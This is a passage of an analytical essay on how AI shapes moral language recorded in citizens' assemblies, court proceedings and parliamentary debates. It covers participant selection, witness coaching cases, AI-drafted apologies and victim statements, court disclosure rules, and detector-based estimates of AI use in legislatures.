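By this standard, an AI that drafts a participant's contribution replaces reasoning, as does an "AI agent" that learns someone's preferences and argues in their place. A tool that asks people what they value and points out tensions in their answers supports reasoning. Chwalisz and colleagues think transcription and translation do almost no harm to participants' skills. A first summary that participants can challenge does some harm but may still be worthwhile. Letting AI work out what the group thinks defeats the purpose of meeting.

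Chwalisz and colleagues' standard concerns what participants learn, but a researcher who wants people's own words needs a different one. In Japanese assemblies, for example, participants have heard an expert and then used an app called Cartographer to answer questions about what they think and what they don't yet understand. Each table looks at the answers on a screen before talking. Chwalisz and colleagues count this as support, and it may well help quiet people to contribute, but the conversation starts from text that AI helped to produce. Transcription is also harmless by their standard, though not for a researcher who needs people's own words.

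Chwalisz and colleagues also count software that filters and prioritises participants' questions as a supportive use. The Finnish experience suggests that it is supportive only if participants can restore what the software removes. Jäske and colleagues recommend that participants review everything AI produces and make the final decision on the text. Participants would then have endorsed the text, but not necessarily composed it. One Finnish moderator also wondered whether people would word their contributions less carefully if they thought of them as raw material for AI.

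### Who answers the letter

About one in 43 of the Finns who received a letter volunteered, and the lottery could choose only from those volunteers. The organisers used Panelot, which is designed to give volunteers similar chances of selection while producing a group that resembles the population. *Fair Algorithms for Selecting Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan et al., 2021) describes its method.

Those two aims conflict. Suppose that 20 of the 186 volunteers had only basic schooling, and the organisers wanted them to fill 17 of the 70 places. Each of the 20 would have an 85% chance of selection, compared with about 32% for everyone else. If there were also quotas for age, sex, housing and region, a crude selection procedure could give someone with an inconvenient combination of traits almost no chance.

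The algorithm works with whole panels rather than individuals. It gives a probability, q, to each panel it might draw, using only panels that meet every quota. A volunteer's chance is the total probability of the panels that include them:

pᵢ = sum of q(P) over every panel P that includes person i

It sets the probabilities so that the lowest chance is as high as possible, then raises the next lowest as far as it can without reducing the first, and so on. It then draws one panel at random. This is about as fair to the volunteers as the quotas allow, but the 7,814 people who received a letter and didn't volunteer have no chance of being selected.

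Quotas also fail when too few people from a particular group volunteer or turn up. Of the 53 Finnish participants whose details Jäske and colleagues report, only one (2%) was 75 or older, compared with 14% of the population. Only 8% had no more than basic schooling, compared with 25% of the population, and 58% were men, even though the organisers held an extra round of recruitment for women. The shortage of older people might not matter much in a discussion of energy policy, but a similar shortage at an assembly on assisted dying would mean that many of the people most directly affected by the question were missing.

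Some forums barely use random selection. Student Compass had planned to select its participants at random, but Kulha and colleagues expected late withdrawals, so they invited everyone who had volunteered for the Finnish-language groups by the first deadline.

Meeting every quota doesn't guarantee that a panel shares the population's opinions, any more than it does for a focus group. If r is the share of people who volunteer, a is support for a proposal among them and b is support among everyone else, then:

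support in the population = r × a + (1 − r) × b

With r at 2.3% and a at 60%, support in the population could in principle be anywhere from 1.4% to 99.1%, depending on b. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but the assembly's data can't show where it lies. The Finnish organisers sent a survey with their invitation that could have revealed how volunteers differed from people who declined, but only three people filled it in without volunteering.

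Recruiting people before they know the topic would reduce this problem. Waller and colleagues had an agency recruit this way for their carbon removal workshops, so enthusiasts and opponents had no special reason to sign up. This may be harder for an assembly that takes several weekends, since people will want to know what they are agreeing to discuss.

### First reactions and considered views

By the end of an assembly, its members know more about the subject than most people and have heard objections that others may never hear. A more effective assembly therefore leaves its members less like the public they came from.

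The Finnish participants' views changed less than one might expect. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average agreement that Finland should speed up the move to renewable energy rose from 7.1 to 7.5, and their agreement that the state should not encourage households to use less energy fell from 3.2 to 2.5. They answered four of ten factual items significantly better at the end. Jäske and colleagues describe the change mostly as a strengthening of existing views, though averages can hide individual shifts in opposite directions. Participants reported little pressure to agree with others, about 2 out of 10 at most, but people may not notice the kind of conformity that affects focus groups.

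A pollster who wants to know what the public thinks today should prefer first reactions. The argument for considered views is that first reactions often rest on very little. Chwalisz and colleagues point out that many people arrive with strong feelings but no worked-out reasons, or with positions picked up from a narrow range of sources. They see a recommendation as more than an average of members' initial opinions, because members have come to understand one another's views and worked on the weaknesses of each solution. The political scientist James Fishkin has long defended a related idea, that a deliberating sample can show what the public would think if it had a good opportunity to consider the question.

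That argument holds only if the members resemble the public at the start and the briefing is fair. The Finnish reply rate casts doubt on the resemblance. The MIT vote shows how much can depend on the choice of experts, since several students changed their minds after hearing that divestment would achieve little. An expert who stressed the symbolic value of divestment might have saved the recommendation without saying anything false.

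The case for considered views is strongest where a moral judgement rests on a mistake of fact. A man might oppose assisted dying because he thinks the proposed law would let doctors act without the patient's consent. If he learns that it wouldn't and changes his mind, his new view reflects his values better than his old one did. But if he believes that nobody should ever help another person to die, days of briefing won't necessarily improve his judgement, and his answer on the first morning deserves as much weight as his answer on the last.

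Researchers can have both if they ask people for their views and reasons before the briefing, record the table talk and ask again at the end. They could also put the same questions to volunteers who lost the lottery (Finland had more than 100). Since chance decided who got a place, the difference between the groups would show how much the assembly had changed people's views, provided analysts adjusted for unequal chances of selection and for dropouts.

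## Courtroom testimony, statements and argument

Whereas members of a citizens' assembly argue about what the law should be, people in court argue about what somebody did, often with a prison sentence or a great deal of money at stake. They blame, excuse, apologise and sometimes forgive, so court records seem to be a rich source of moral expression. A single case file can contain both a witness's spontaneous answer and a letter that the defendant spent two weeks writing at home, and AI can shape the letter much more easily than the answer.

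| Kind of language | How people produce it | Moral content | Main openings for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers under cross-examination | Aloud and at once, to questions the witness hasn't seen | Excuses, denials and blame, mostly implied | Forbidden preparation; live prompting through a hidden device |
| Written witness statements | A lawyer or police officer usually drafts them from an interview | Little, because witnesses should keep to facts | Preparation |
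| Victim statements | The victim writes one, or a police officer does so from an interview | Harm, blame, sometimes forgiveness | Preparation |
| Apology letters and character references | At home, with no one watching | Remorse and praise | Preparation |
| Lawyers' argument | Mostly in writing, then aloud before a judge who interrupts | Justification and excuse on a client's behalf | Preparation, which courts often allow |
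| Judges' remarks | Aloud or in writing, after time to think | Blame, and reasons for a penalty | Preparation |

Absorption can affect all six, and court reporters or transcription software can alter anything people say aloud.

### Why cross-examination is hard to script

In cross-examination, a lawyer questions a witness the other side called. The witness doesn't see the questions beforehand and has to answer within seconds, in front of a judge. An in-person interview can offer the same protection against AI-written answers, but an interviewer usually wants the participant to feel comfortable and has little reason to suspect a rehearsed answer. A cross-examiner looks for rehearsed answers and can immediately ask about anything that seems wrong, and the judge can order the witness to hand over a phone.

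English courts also forbid anyone to coach a witness. The Court of Appeal restated the reasons in *R v FGD* (2026), quoting a 2005 ruling. A dishonest witness will use coaching to improve a story, and an honest one may unknowingly shift the emphasis of her evidence towards what she now thinks is a more accurate version. American lawyers, by contrast, may rehearse a witness's testimony as long as they don't encourage her to say anything false, so American testimony is more open to preparation, whether by a person or a chatbot.

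Witnesses say little in their own words during cross-examination, because lawyers ask leading questions, which suggest their own answers. Suppose a lawyer asks, "You could see she was drunk, and you let her drive home?" and the witness replies, "Yes." The lawyer chose the word "let", which carries the accusation, so a dataset that attributed this judgement to the witness would be wrong. Witnesses reveal more when they resist a question, for example by answering, "I didn't let her do anything. She took the keys off the table." Such excuses, improvised under pressure and in the witness's own words, are probably the best moral material in a trial transcript.

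### Coaching by phone and by chatbot

One witness, a claimant in *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta* (2026), did get live help. The case was a High Court dispute over a property company, and its outcome depended partly on which witnesses the judge believed, according to Solicitors Journal's *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta Limited*. Legal Futures' *High Court* describes his evidence, which he gave in January through an interpreter. He kept pausing before he replied. The opposing barrister heard interference coming from around him and, knowing that smart glasses existed, asked if the witness could take his glasses off. The interpreter, sitting next to him, had heard the noise too. A few questions after he removed the glasses, a voice came out of the phone in his jacket.

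The judge found that the witness had been on a call through the glasses since before he entered the witness box, and that somebody had been helping him with his answers. He said he thought ChatGPT had caused the voice. The judge did not believe him and rejected all of his evidence.

The coach was a person on a phone line, whom the judge did not need to identify, so the case is not an example of AI-written testimony. But it shows that a witness can receive answers in the witness box, and anyone could connect a chatbot to the same equipment. The interpreter probably made the coaching easier, because translating each question gave the coach more time to think. The opposing barrister still noticed after several questions.

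The noise gave him away, but Legal Futures quotes another barrister, Saara Idelbi, who points out that a chatbot sending text to a lens might be silent. She also mentions stories of people without lawyers using a chatbot's voice mode in court to get answers to a judge's questions. These accounts are anecdotal, but courts tend to hear about coaching only when it goes wrong, so a single known case is poor evidence that coaching is rare.

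*R v FGD* concerned how the complainant in a rape trial, the only prosecution witness, had prepared for court. After a day of cross-examination about where they had been on the night in question, the complainant found screenshots at home to support their account. The defence asked to see everything on the complainant's phone, and the judge ordered a full download. It contained two documents with a summary of the complainant's recollections, followed by 24 likely questions from a defence lawyer and suggested answers, under headings such as consent and physical evidence. The complainant said they had used AI to prepare. The defence suspected a human coach, but the appeal went ahead on the basis that AI had written the documents.

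The trial judge stopped the case because he thought nobody could now tell which answers were the complainant's own. In June, the Court of Appeal overruled him. The judges agreed that the AI's involvement was forbidden coaching, but thought a jury could allow for it. The complainant's main account was apparently a police interview recorded years earlier, long before any AI was involved, so only the answers under cross-examination were in doubt. Human coaching also usually happens in private, but the AI had left a complete written record that a jury could read.

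A researcher with access to the early interview, the chatbot's suggestions and the later answers could compare them to see what the AI had changed. This is impossible with almost any other spoken record, but few researchers will get such access, particularly in sexual cases. The discovery also depended on the complainant volunteering the screenshots. The Court of Appeal noted that the police do not routinely search complainants' phones, and thought this case was unlikely to be the only one.

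### The witness's own words

Rules on written evidence are meant to keep AI out by other means, since nobody watches a person write. English civil courts require a witness statement to be in the witness's "own words" where practicable, but a solicitor usually drafts it from an interview. The stricter rules of the Business and Property Courts allow this as long as the statement doesn't go beyond the notes of what the witness said. In *Oneta*, the claimant signed statements in English, a language he said he couldn't read, and the judge found that other people had prepared them. So even a witness statement from 2015 is weak evidence of how the witness talks.

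Two sets of proposals would add a declaration about AI. The first is in *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a February 2026 consultation paper from the Civil Justice Council, which reviews civil justice in England and Wales. A lawyer who helped with a trial witness statement would declare that AI had not generated its content or altered, embellished, strengthened, diluted or rephrased the witness's evidence. AI transcription would remain acceptable.

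The Council's final report, published on 29 October 2026, uses different wording. Witnesses of fact, who describe what they saw or did, would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statement, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The working group said it was concerned with the result of using AI rather than the use itself. Expert witnesses may use AI but would have to explain how. The report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. They are not yet rules, because a separate committee would have to write them into a practice direction.

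Lawyers already disagree about what "influenced" covers. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports a worry that it could include routine preparation and research. Suppose a tenant suing her landlord over damp asks a chatbot what matters in such a claim before she writes her statement. It tells her that dates matter, so she includes many she would otherwise have left out. She chose every word and all of it is true, but AI clearly influenced the substance.

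Suppose she tells her solicitor, "He couldn't be bothered with us," and software changes this to "The landlord failed to respond adequately." The February wording would cover that change, because it includes rephrasing and diluting. The October wording might not, since one could argue that the substance is the same. The change may not matter to a court, which mainly needs to know whether the landlord responded, but someone studying moral expression loses the contempt in the original sentence. A signed declaration on the October model would therefore be useful evidence of where the facts came from, but much weaker evidence of who composed the text.

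Enforcement is another difficulty. The Civil Justice Council admits in its consultation paper that AI could produce misleading statements unless lawyers have to keep notes or recordings of their interviews with witnesses. The proposals also leave out people without lawyers, who may have only a chatbot to help them. The final report calls for urgent work on guidance for them.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales already has a stricter rule. Its practice note requires affidavits (sworn written statements) and witness statements to include a statement that AI did not generate their content, according to the Civil Justice Council. Using AI even for a document attached to a witness statement requires the court's permission, which is reserved for exceptional cases. The version that took effect in February 2025 also applies the ban to character references. This makes New South Wales one of the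 few places where a researcher could collect recent letters of moral praise whose authors had all declared that AI did not write them. Some of these declarations could be false, since an author who knows about the rule may hide having used a chatbot.

### Remorse, praise and harm

Courts read character references, defendants' letters and victim statements mainly when deciding a sentence. They contain the most open moral language in a case file. A neighbour writes that the defendant drove her mother to hospital every week for a year, a defendant writes that he is ashamed, and a victim describes being afraid to go to bed. These documents are also the easiest to produce with a chatbot, because their authors write them in private, seldom have practice, and badly want them to work.

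In the Win case, a New Zealand arson sentencing in February 2026, the defendant offered letters of apology that AI had written. The judge tried two chatbots to see what they would produce. Defence counsel asked for a 10% reduction in sentence for remorse, and the judge allowed 5%.

Comparing a letter with a chatbot's output is a weaker test than it may seem, because apologies resemble one another whoever writes them. Suppose chatbots write half of all such letters, and 90% of those look like a fresh chatbot letter, but so do 30% of the letters people write themselves. A letter that looks like a chatbot's then has a 75% chance of being one (0.45 ÷ 0.60), so one in four of the defendants who submitted such letters would be under suspicion only for writing a conventional apology. These numbers are invented, but a judge would need real ones to know how much the resemblance proves.

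A defendant who has AI write his apology may still feel remorse. He may write badly and have wanted to get it right. But with an apology, unlike most statements, the work of composing it is part of the evidence. Someone who writes "I keep thinking about your daughter's room" has to have thought about the room, while someone who approves the same sentence from an AI may agree with it completely after thinking about it for only a second. So I'd leave AI-drafted apologies out of any collection meant to show how people express remorse, even where the sender stands by every word.

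*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes an English case in which a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement. The defendant, Jerome Gibson, had pleaded guilty to wounding-type violence, threats with a blade and criminal damage. The officer gave Copilot the transcript of the victim's interview, asked for the "most impactful" statement possible, and told it to aim for the highest sentence and make the reader weep. The sentencing judge recognised the result as rhetoric and relied on only two facts that the victim had actually mentioned, that Gibson wore a balaclava and that she feared he meant to kill her. The appeal judges were satisfied that the statement had not increased his 44-month sentence, but called the officer's conduct deplorable.

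The judge could still establish the facts from the interview transcript, but nobody could verify the statement's moral language that way, because the officer had asked the software to supply the feeling. A researcher studying how this woman judged the man who attacked her should use the interview and ignore the statement. The officer was also under investigation over other cases, so there may be more statements like this one.

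The best-known use of AI at a sentencing was a video of Christopher Pelkey, who died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona in 2021. His family played it in court in May 2025. In the video, he seemed to address the man who shot him and forgive him. AI supplied the face and voice, but his sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words. She said she was not ready to forgive the man herself and had tried to write what her brother would have said. The judge praised the video and sentenced the man to ten and a half years, a year more than the prosecution had asked for.

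The wording of the Pelkey statement may be freer of AI than that of many ordinary-looking letters, but its attribution is a problem. A transcript would list Pelkey, who had been dead for more than three years, as forgiving his killer. His sister, who wrote the words, did not share the sentiment, and he never had the chance to approve them. The statement is good evidence only of what she believed about his character.

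No one appears to have measured how many apology letters, references or victim statements involve AI. English rules offer little help, because the Civil Justice Council deals only with civil cases and these documents are used mainly in criminal ones. In *R v FGD*, the judges suggested that the police, prosecutors and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee consider regulating AI too.

### Lawyers and judges

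Lawyers produce more explicit moral reasoning than anyone else in court. A defence barrister asking for mercy may argue that a man who stole to feed an addiction deserves less blame than one who stole for profit, and answer the obvious objection before the prosecutor raises it. But barristers argue for whoever instructs them, and many would have argued the other side with equal force. Researchers can use their speeches to collect the reasons that can support a position, but will learn little about how many people accept them.

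Lawyers can also use AI to prepare their arguments. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council's final report rejected a general duty to declare AI use in skeleton arguments, the written outlines that barristers submit before a hearing, because lawyers are already responsible for these documents. Some American courts do require disclosure. In the Northern District of Texas, a lawyer who prepares a brief with generative AI must say so on the first page, so researchers can at least identify the briefs in which lawyers disclosed it. Exchanges in which a judge interrupts and the lawyer has to answer should contain less prepared text than the written argument.

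A judge's sentencing remarks come closer to a sincere moral judgement. The judge says how blameworthy the defendant is and why, and has to defend the result if there is an appeal. But judges in England and Wales now have Copilot on their computer system, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), and senior judges have publicly endorsed using such tools. Access alone doesn't show that any judge drafts remarks with it. Judges also use set phrases from sentencing guidelines, so two sets of remarks can sound alike with no AI involved. And the law may require a penalty that the judge would not have chosen.

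### Who reaches a courtroom

Hardly any US federal criminal cases involve cross-examination, because so few go to trial. Pew Research Center found that of 71,954 defendants in the 2022 fiscal year, 89.5% pleaded guilty, 8.2% had their cases dismissed and 2.3% went to trial. About 91% were convicted, by plea or by verdict, and could therefore give the judge letters of apology and references from friends.

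So the documents written for sentencing could come from about 40 times as many defendants as trial testimony does. They are much more representative of people accused of crimes, but also the most open to AI use. A researcher who keeps only cross-examination gets speech less influenced by AI, but from a small and unusual set of cases.

Trials are rare in civil courts too. In *The Vanishing Trial* (2004), Marc Galanter found that the share of US federal civil cases ending in a trial fell from 11.5% in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. The cases that remain are not a random sample of disputes, for a reason that economists set out in a simple model. Suppose a claim is worth J, the claimant puts her chance of winning at p, the defendant puts it at q, and a trial would cost them C and D respectively, with each side paying its own costs. The claimant will accept any offer above pJ − C, and the defendant will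 pay anything up to qJ + D. They can't settle if her minimum is higher than his maximum:

pJ − C > qJ + D, which is the same as (p − q)J > C + D

When $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $20,000, the plaintiff and defendant go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 40 percentage points. If both put it at 80%, or both at 20%, they settle. George Priest and Benjamin Klein therefore concluded in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that trials come disproportionately from cases where the outcome is hard to predict. Disputes over a wrong that everybody recognises tend to end in a private agreement, often with a promise of silence, and leave no testimony.

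The model assumes that both sides care only about money. Someone who wants a judge to declare publicly that she was right may refuse a generous settlement offer, and such people probably have more to say about right and wrong than those who settle. Trials would then contain more moral talk and be even less typical of disputes.

The people in these cases also don't resemble the public. Most criminal defendants are men, companies bring many civil claims, and witnesses are there because they happened to see something. Rules of evidence also restrict what witnesses may say. As Dolan and Hill explain, a witness of fact should not offer unauthorised opinions, comment on other people's evidence or argue the case. For example, a woman who watched her neighbour neglect his dog for a year can say that the dog's ribs showed, but she isn't supposed to judge the neighbour's character.

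### Juries

Jurors come closer than anyone else in court to a cross-section of the public. Officials summon them at random, usually from lists such as the electoral register. They hear both sides, then talk until they agree on whether someone is to blame. In England they give up their phones while they deliberate, which makes it very difficult to consult an AI. A recording of their deliberations would be among the best evidence of moral reasoning that any public institution could supply.

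No recordings of jury deliberations are available for recent cases. In England and Wales, it is a crime to disclose what jurors said in the jury room, or to ask them about it, with narrow exceptions such as investigating misconduct. American jurors can usually talk about a case once it is over, but by then they are giving journalists or researchers a tidied account from memory. In the late 1990s, the Arizona courts allowed a team led by Shari Diamond and Neil Vidmar to film the deliberations of 50 civil juries under strict confidentiality rules. Those tapes predate ChatGPT by more than 20 years, so they are free of chatbot influence, but other researchers can't simply ask for copies.

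Secrecy protects jurors from pressure, and few courts are likely to give it up for research. The usual substitute is a mock jury, in which researchers recruit people to watch a staged or recorded trial and then film them deliberating. Researchers can take away participants' phones and choose a case that raises the moral question they want to study. But the participants know that nobody will go to prison, and they are volunteers, whereas a court can compel people to attend.

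American jury selection is a more promising source. Lawyers or the judge question potential jurors, often aloud and in open court, and a court reporter records the answers. In death penalty cases, they ask each person whether they could vote for death. Many people have to explain, under oath and in front of strangers, when they think executing a murderer is right, and a follow-up question may force them to work out a position they had never put into words. Some will have completed a questionnaire first, and some will say whatever they think will get them excused. Still, the court summons people at random instead of relying on volunteers, and it asks them for their moral opinions, which legal proceedings rarely ask of ordinary people.

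## Parliamentary speeches and debate

Legislators state moral opinions as part of their job, and parliaments publish nearly everything they say, with each speaker's name and party and often a record of how that person voted. Researchers can download decades of these records for free. But the records combine several kinds of text, and members compose only some of it as they speak.

### Who writes a member's words

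Members prepare most speeches beforehand, and many read out words that may never have been their own. Smith (2026) complains in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* ("digital asbestos" is his name for AI) that Canadian MPs depend on talking points from their leaders' offices, and that civil servants write backbenchers' speeches on certain bills. *Why are MPs speaking more often but for less time?* (Bhattacharya and Holden Bates, 2024) reports that British MPs' staffs have grown since the 1970s and that MPs regard speeches as one of the most important parts of their work. So even a speech from 2015, which contains no chatbot text, may have been written by an assistant and only endorsed by the member.

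An intervention is a brief interruption that requires the permission of the person speaking. It usually responds to something that person has just said, so the member intervening has little time to write it down first.

Oral questions fall somewhere between the two. In the House of Commons, a minister sees the first question in advance but usually not the follow-up, which the member may have written days earlier. The minister's reply is often less scripted than the follow-up itself, though officials supply a folder of suggested answers.

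Time limits affect how much reasoning parliamentary speeches contain. Bhattacharya and Holden Bates report that the default limit for a backbench speech in the Commons has fallen from between six and eight minutes to four or five, and that it sometimes drops to two late in a debate. They doubt that anyone can justify a position and answer counterarguments in two or three minutes.

Members also submit written questions, which government departments answer in writing. MPs submitted an average of 296 per sitting day between 2010 and 2024, and 604 in the second half of 2025, according to the Hansard Society's *Will key Government bills pass by the end of the parliamentary Session?* (2026). The government has suggested AI as a possible cause. But the number of early day motions, which MPs use to put an opinion on record, also doubled. The Hansard Society thinks larger staffs and pressure to look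 busy may explain part of both increases. MPs mostly use written questions to get information, so the questions contain little moral reasoning.

Finally, ministers announce decisions in written statements, which officials usually draft. Nobody reads these aloud, but the most careful study of AI in the UK Parliament is about them.

### A detector for written statements and motions

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier for English and another for Swedish. For each language, they had Google's Gemini summarise 1,400 texts from 2014 to 2020, then had a model write a new text from each summary. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions and half the English ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the other half. The team chose this method because a politician would probably start with a few key points and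 ask a chatbot for the rest.

The classifier gives a text a score:

s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f records the occurrences of a particular word or pair of words. Its weight, w, is positive if the word or pair is more typical of the AI versions and negative if it is more typical of the human ones, and α is a constant. The classifier labels a passage as AI if it scores zero or more. People tended to write "UK" where the models wrote "United Kingdom". Replacing "United Kingdom" with "UK" in an AI-written passage lowered its score from 13.6 to 8.8, still well above zero. The classifier is harder to fool than a count of "delve" because no single word decides the result.

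Suvanto and colleagues applied the classifiers to 4,209 UK texts from January 2021 to April 2026 and 13,565 Swedish texts from autumn 2021 to April 2026. They scored each text as a whole, then scored its paragraphs separately and counted the texts with at least one flagged paragraph.

| UK, by year | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph | Sweden, by session | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph |
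|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.35% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.51% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 0.99% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.44% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.66% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.09% | 2023–24 | 1.85% | 4.06% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.09% | 2024–25 | 4.73% | 7.99% |
| 2026 | 2.12% | 15.45% | 2025–26 | 6.47% | 9.43% |

The team searched the texts for the names of chatbots and related terms, and found none that disclosed using AI.

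Press coverage has muddled what these figures measure. The Swedish texts are motions, members' proposals for what parliament ought to do. The UK texts are written statements, but Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* and Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) call them motions, and the paper sometimes does too. Euronews' headline, *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026), mentions speeches, which the study did not measure. Suvanto and colleagues avoided transcribed speech because it can keep traces of spontaneity that are hard to make a model imitate, which would have spoiled the training data. Their UK result is mostly evidence about government departments and provides little evidence of how an ordinary MP argues.

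### Correcting for false alarms

The UK statements that the classifier flagged in 2021 predate ChatGPT, so they were all false alarms, and some of the 15.45% in 2026 must be too. If p is the true share of statements with an AI paragraph, f the false-alarm rate and m the share of AI-assisted statements that the classifier misses, then:

share flagged = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

which gives

p = (share flagged − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

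If f is 2.35% and the classifier missed no AI-assisted statements, the true share p is 0.1310 ÷ 0.9765, or about 13.4%. Any misses would raise the estimate; if the classifier missed 30% of the AI-assisted statements, p would be about 19.4%.

The detector probably misses some AI-assisted text, because Suvanto and colleagues trained it on text that a model wrote from scratch, whereas an official may use one only to make a paragraph clearer. They also ignored paragraphs shorter than about 30 words and those with uncertain scores.

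The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Nearly all of the 3.51% for 2022 must be false alarms, since only December came after ChatGPT's release. Using that rate instead of 2021's 2.35% lowers the estimate for 2026 to 12.4%. The 2021 rate is based on only about 18 statements, so the difference between the two years may be chance. But the false-alarm rate could also change as ministers' subjects and vocabulary do, particularly when a new government takes office, as one did in July 2024.

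Holyrood reports that AI use by MPs has quadrupled in four years. That fits a rise from 3.51% to 15.45%, but the comparison counts false positives from 2022 as real AI use.

### "I rise to speak"

The best-known evidence about AI in Westminster speeches is the increased use of the phrase "I rise to speak". PoliticsHome counted it 601 times in both Houses in the first eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024 and 227 in 2023. Mike Reader, a Labour MP, told PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI* that ChatGPT begins parliamentary speeches with "I rise to speak in support of…", and that he and his staff play a kind of bingo with such phrases.

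Use of the phrase has risen more than fourfold since 2024, but 2024 is a poor baseline. Parliament closed at the end of May for the July election, and MPs returned for only a few weeks before the summer recess, so there were fewer debates. More than half the MPs elected that July were new. They were in Parliament for the whole period counted in 2025 but very little of the one counted in 2024, and newcomers may open more formally or copy one another. The phrase was still about 2.6 times as common in 2025 as in 2023, which is a large increase.

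It could be largely due to ChatGPT, but the count can't show that, because new assistants who learned to write speeches from the same examples might produce the same opening. Czuma (2026), in *The em—dash em—beds in Congress*, faced a similar difficulty with US congressional press releases. Their use of the long dashes typical of chatbots more than doubled in 2025 after four stable years, but Czuma acknowledges that staff turnover after the 2024 election may explain part of the rise. A phrase count also misses AI-written speeches that open differently.

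The phrase may also no longer be a useful sign of AI writing. In September 2025, the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat mocked Labour members in the chamber for repeating it and called it an Americanism, according to The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*. Anyone who heard him can delete that opening from a draft and keep the rest, so a fall in its use in 2026 would be no better evidence of human writing than the fall of "delve" was in podcasts.

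### What members and staff say they do

Reader said that many MPs use ChatGPT every day to draft letters and speeches. In 2022 the Conservative Luke Evans gave a speech written by AI, but he told PoliticsHome he would worry about anyone who outsourced opinions to a computer. Fellow Conservative Ben Obese-Jecty thinks members should write speeches from scratch to develop their own style. These few MPs chose to talk to a journalist, and a member who reads out AI speeches every week has little reason to do the same.

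The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* drew on interviews with more than two dozen US lawmakers and staffers in August 2026. Staff said they used AI to write speeches and press releases, sort letters from constituents and prepare questions for hearings. One Republican aide's subcommittee had used it to suggest witnesses and help write the questions members asked them. A question at a hearing can therefore sound conversational even though AI drafted it days earlier.

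Practice varies by office. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets her staff use AI, but not to write floor speeches, and holds unannounced inspections. A Democratic aide said his office was exploring how to feed AI his boss's past statements so that it could write in the same voice, which would presumably make the text harder to identify as AI-written.

The tools available may also affect which moral statements AI writes. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for a version of Microsoft's Copilot that will not criticise parties or politicians. A staffer can use it to praise a retiring teacher but has to use something else to attack an opponent.

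Everyone with a parliamentary account at Westminster can use Copilot Chat. The Commons office that helps members draft bills keeps no record of whether its staff use it, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Legislative Drafting* (2026).

### Running detectors on speeches

*The Economist* ran parliamentary debates through the AI detector Pangram and published the results in September 2026. AI helped compose about one in ten words spoken in British debates, according to a Croatian version of the article, Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026). Smith puts the share at about a fifth in the Canadian House of Commons, about the same in Australia, and higher in the House of Lords than in the British Commons. Ritchie and Baxter (2026) reported Canadian MPs' reactions in *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons*,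 and some MPs flatly denied using AI for their statements.

Smith finds the Canadian figure high at first sight, since detectors make mistakes and much parliamentary speech is rote. A small study of the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, partly addresses this doubt. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) paired each of 300 speech samples from after ChatGPT's release with an earlier one of similar length and from the same type of business. Pangram flagged 43 of the later samples and none of the earlier ones. With no false alarms in 300 samples, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%, so rote phrasing alone can't explain the result, at least in Wales.

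Pangram flagged 1% of samples in 2024–25, 15% in early 2026 and 27% after the Welsh election in May 2026. The totals imply 100 samples in each period, so the last figure has a margin of error of about nine points. The election also brought in new members, so the final increase is hard to interpret, as with the Westminster phrase count.

Estimates for the US Congress differ more. Decker, in *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, ran the Congressional Record from January 2023 onward through the detector Pangram and found that AI had largely written about 3% of floor speeches. Counting speeches with lighter AI help would almost double that share. Gillham (2026), in *Likely AI Language Surged Across the Congressional Record*, used a detector sold by his own company, Originality.ai. The detector flagged 8.4% of floor remarks in 2025 and 12.2% between January and mid-August 2026. Gillham left out remarks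 of 100 words or fewer, where AI text is likely to be rarest.

The measured share of AI use also depends heavily on whether one counts speeches or words. Suppose a debate has ten prepared speeches of 1,000 words and 90 interventions of 50 words, and AI wrote two of the speeches. AI then wrote 2% of the contributions but about 14% of the words (2,000 of 14,500). *The Economist*'s tenth and Decker's 3% could therefore describe rather similar behaviour.

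Decker's most useful comparison is between speeches in Congress and the written "extensions of remarks" that members can add to the record without delivering them. The same detector found that AI largely wrote 26% of the extensions, nearly nine times the share for speeches. Many of the extensions are congratulations and commendations, so some of the gap may come from their subject matter rather than from whether they were spoken aloud.

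AI use seems especially common in ceremonial praise. In *Politician Reading AI Residue Reveals a Larger AI Pattern* (2026), Gillham examined English-language remarks of more than 100 words in the legislature of New Brunswick, Canada, over the 12 months to May 2026. An AI detector flagged 59.3% of condolences and congratulations, compared with 25.3% of members' other statements and 21.5% of ministers' statements. AI has probably shaped these tributes more than any other part of the record, yet they are a natural source for researchers studying what people admire in one another.

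Gillham began the study after Bill Oliver, a member of the legislature, appeared to read out a chatbot's drafting notes during a 34-minute speech. One note included the phrase "a more developed and flowing version of the section". The detector had flagged 26.5% of his earlier remarks, almost exactly the average for members who spoke often, so he seems to have been an ordinary user who forgot to delete a line.

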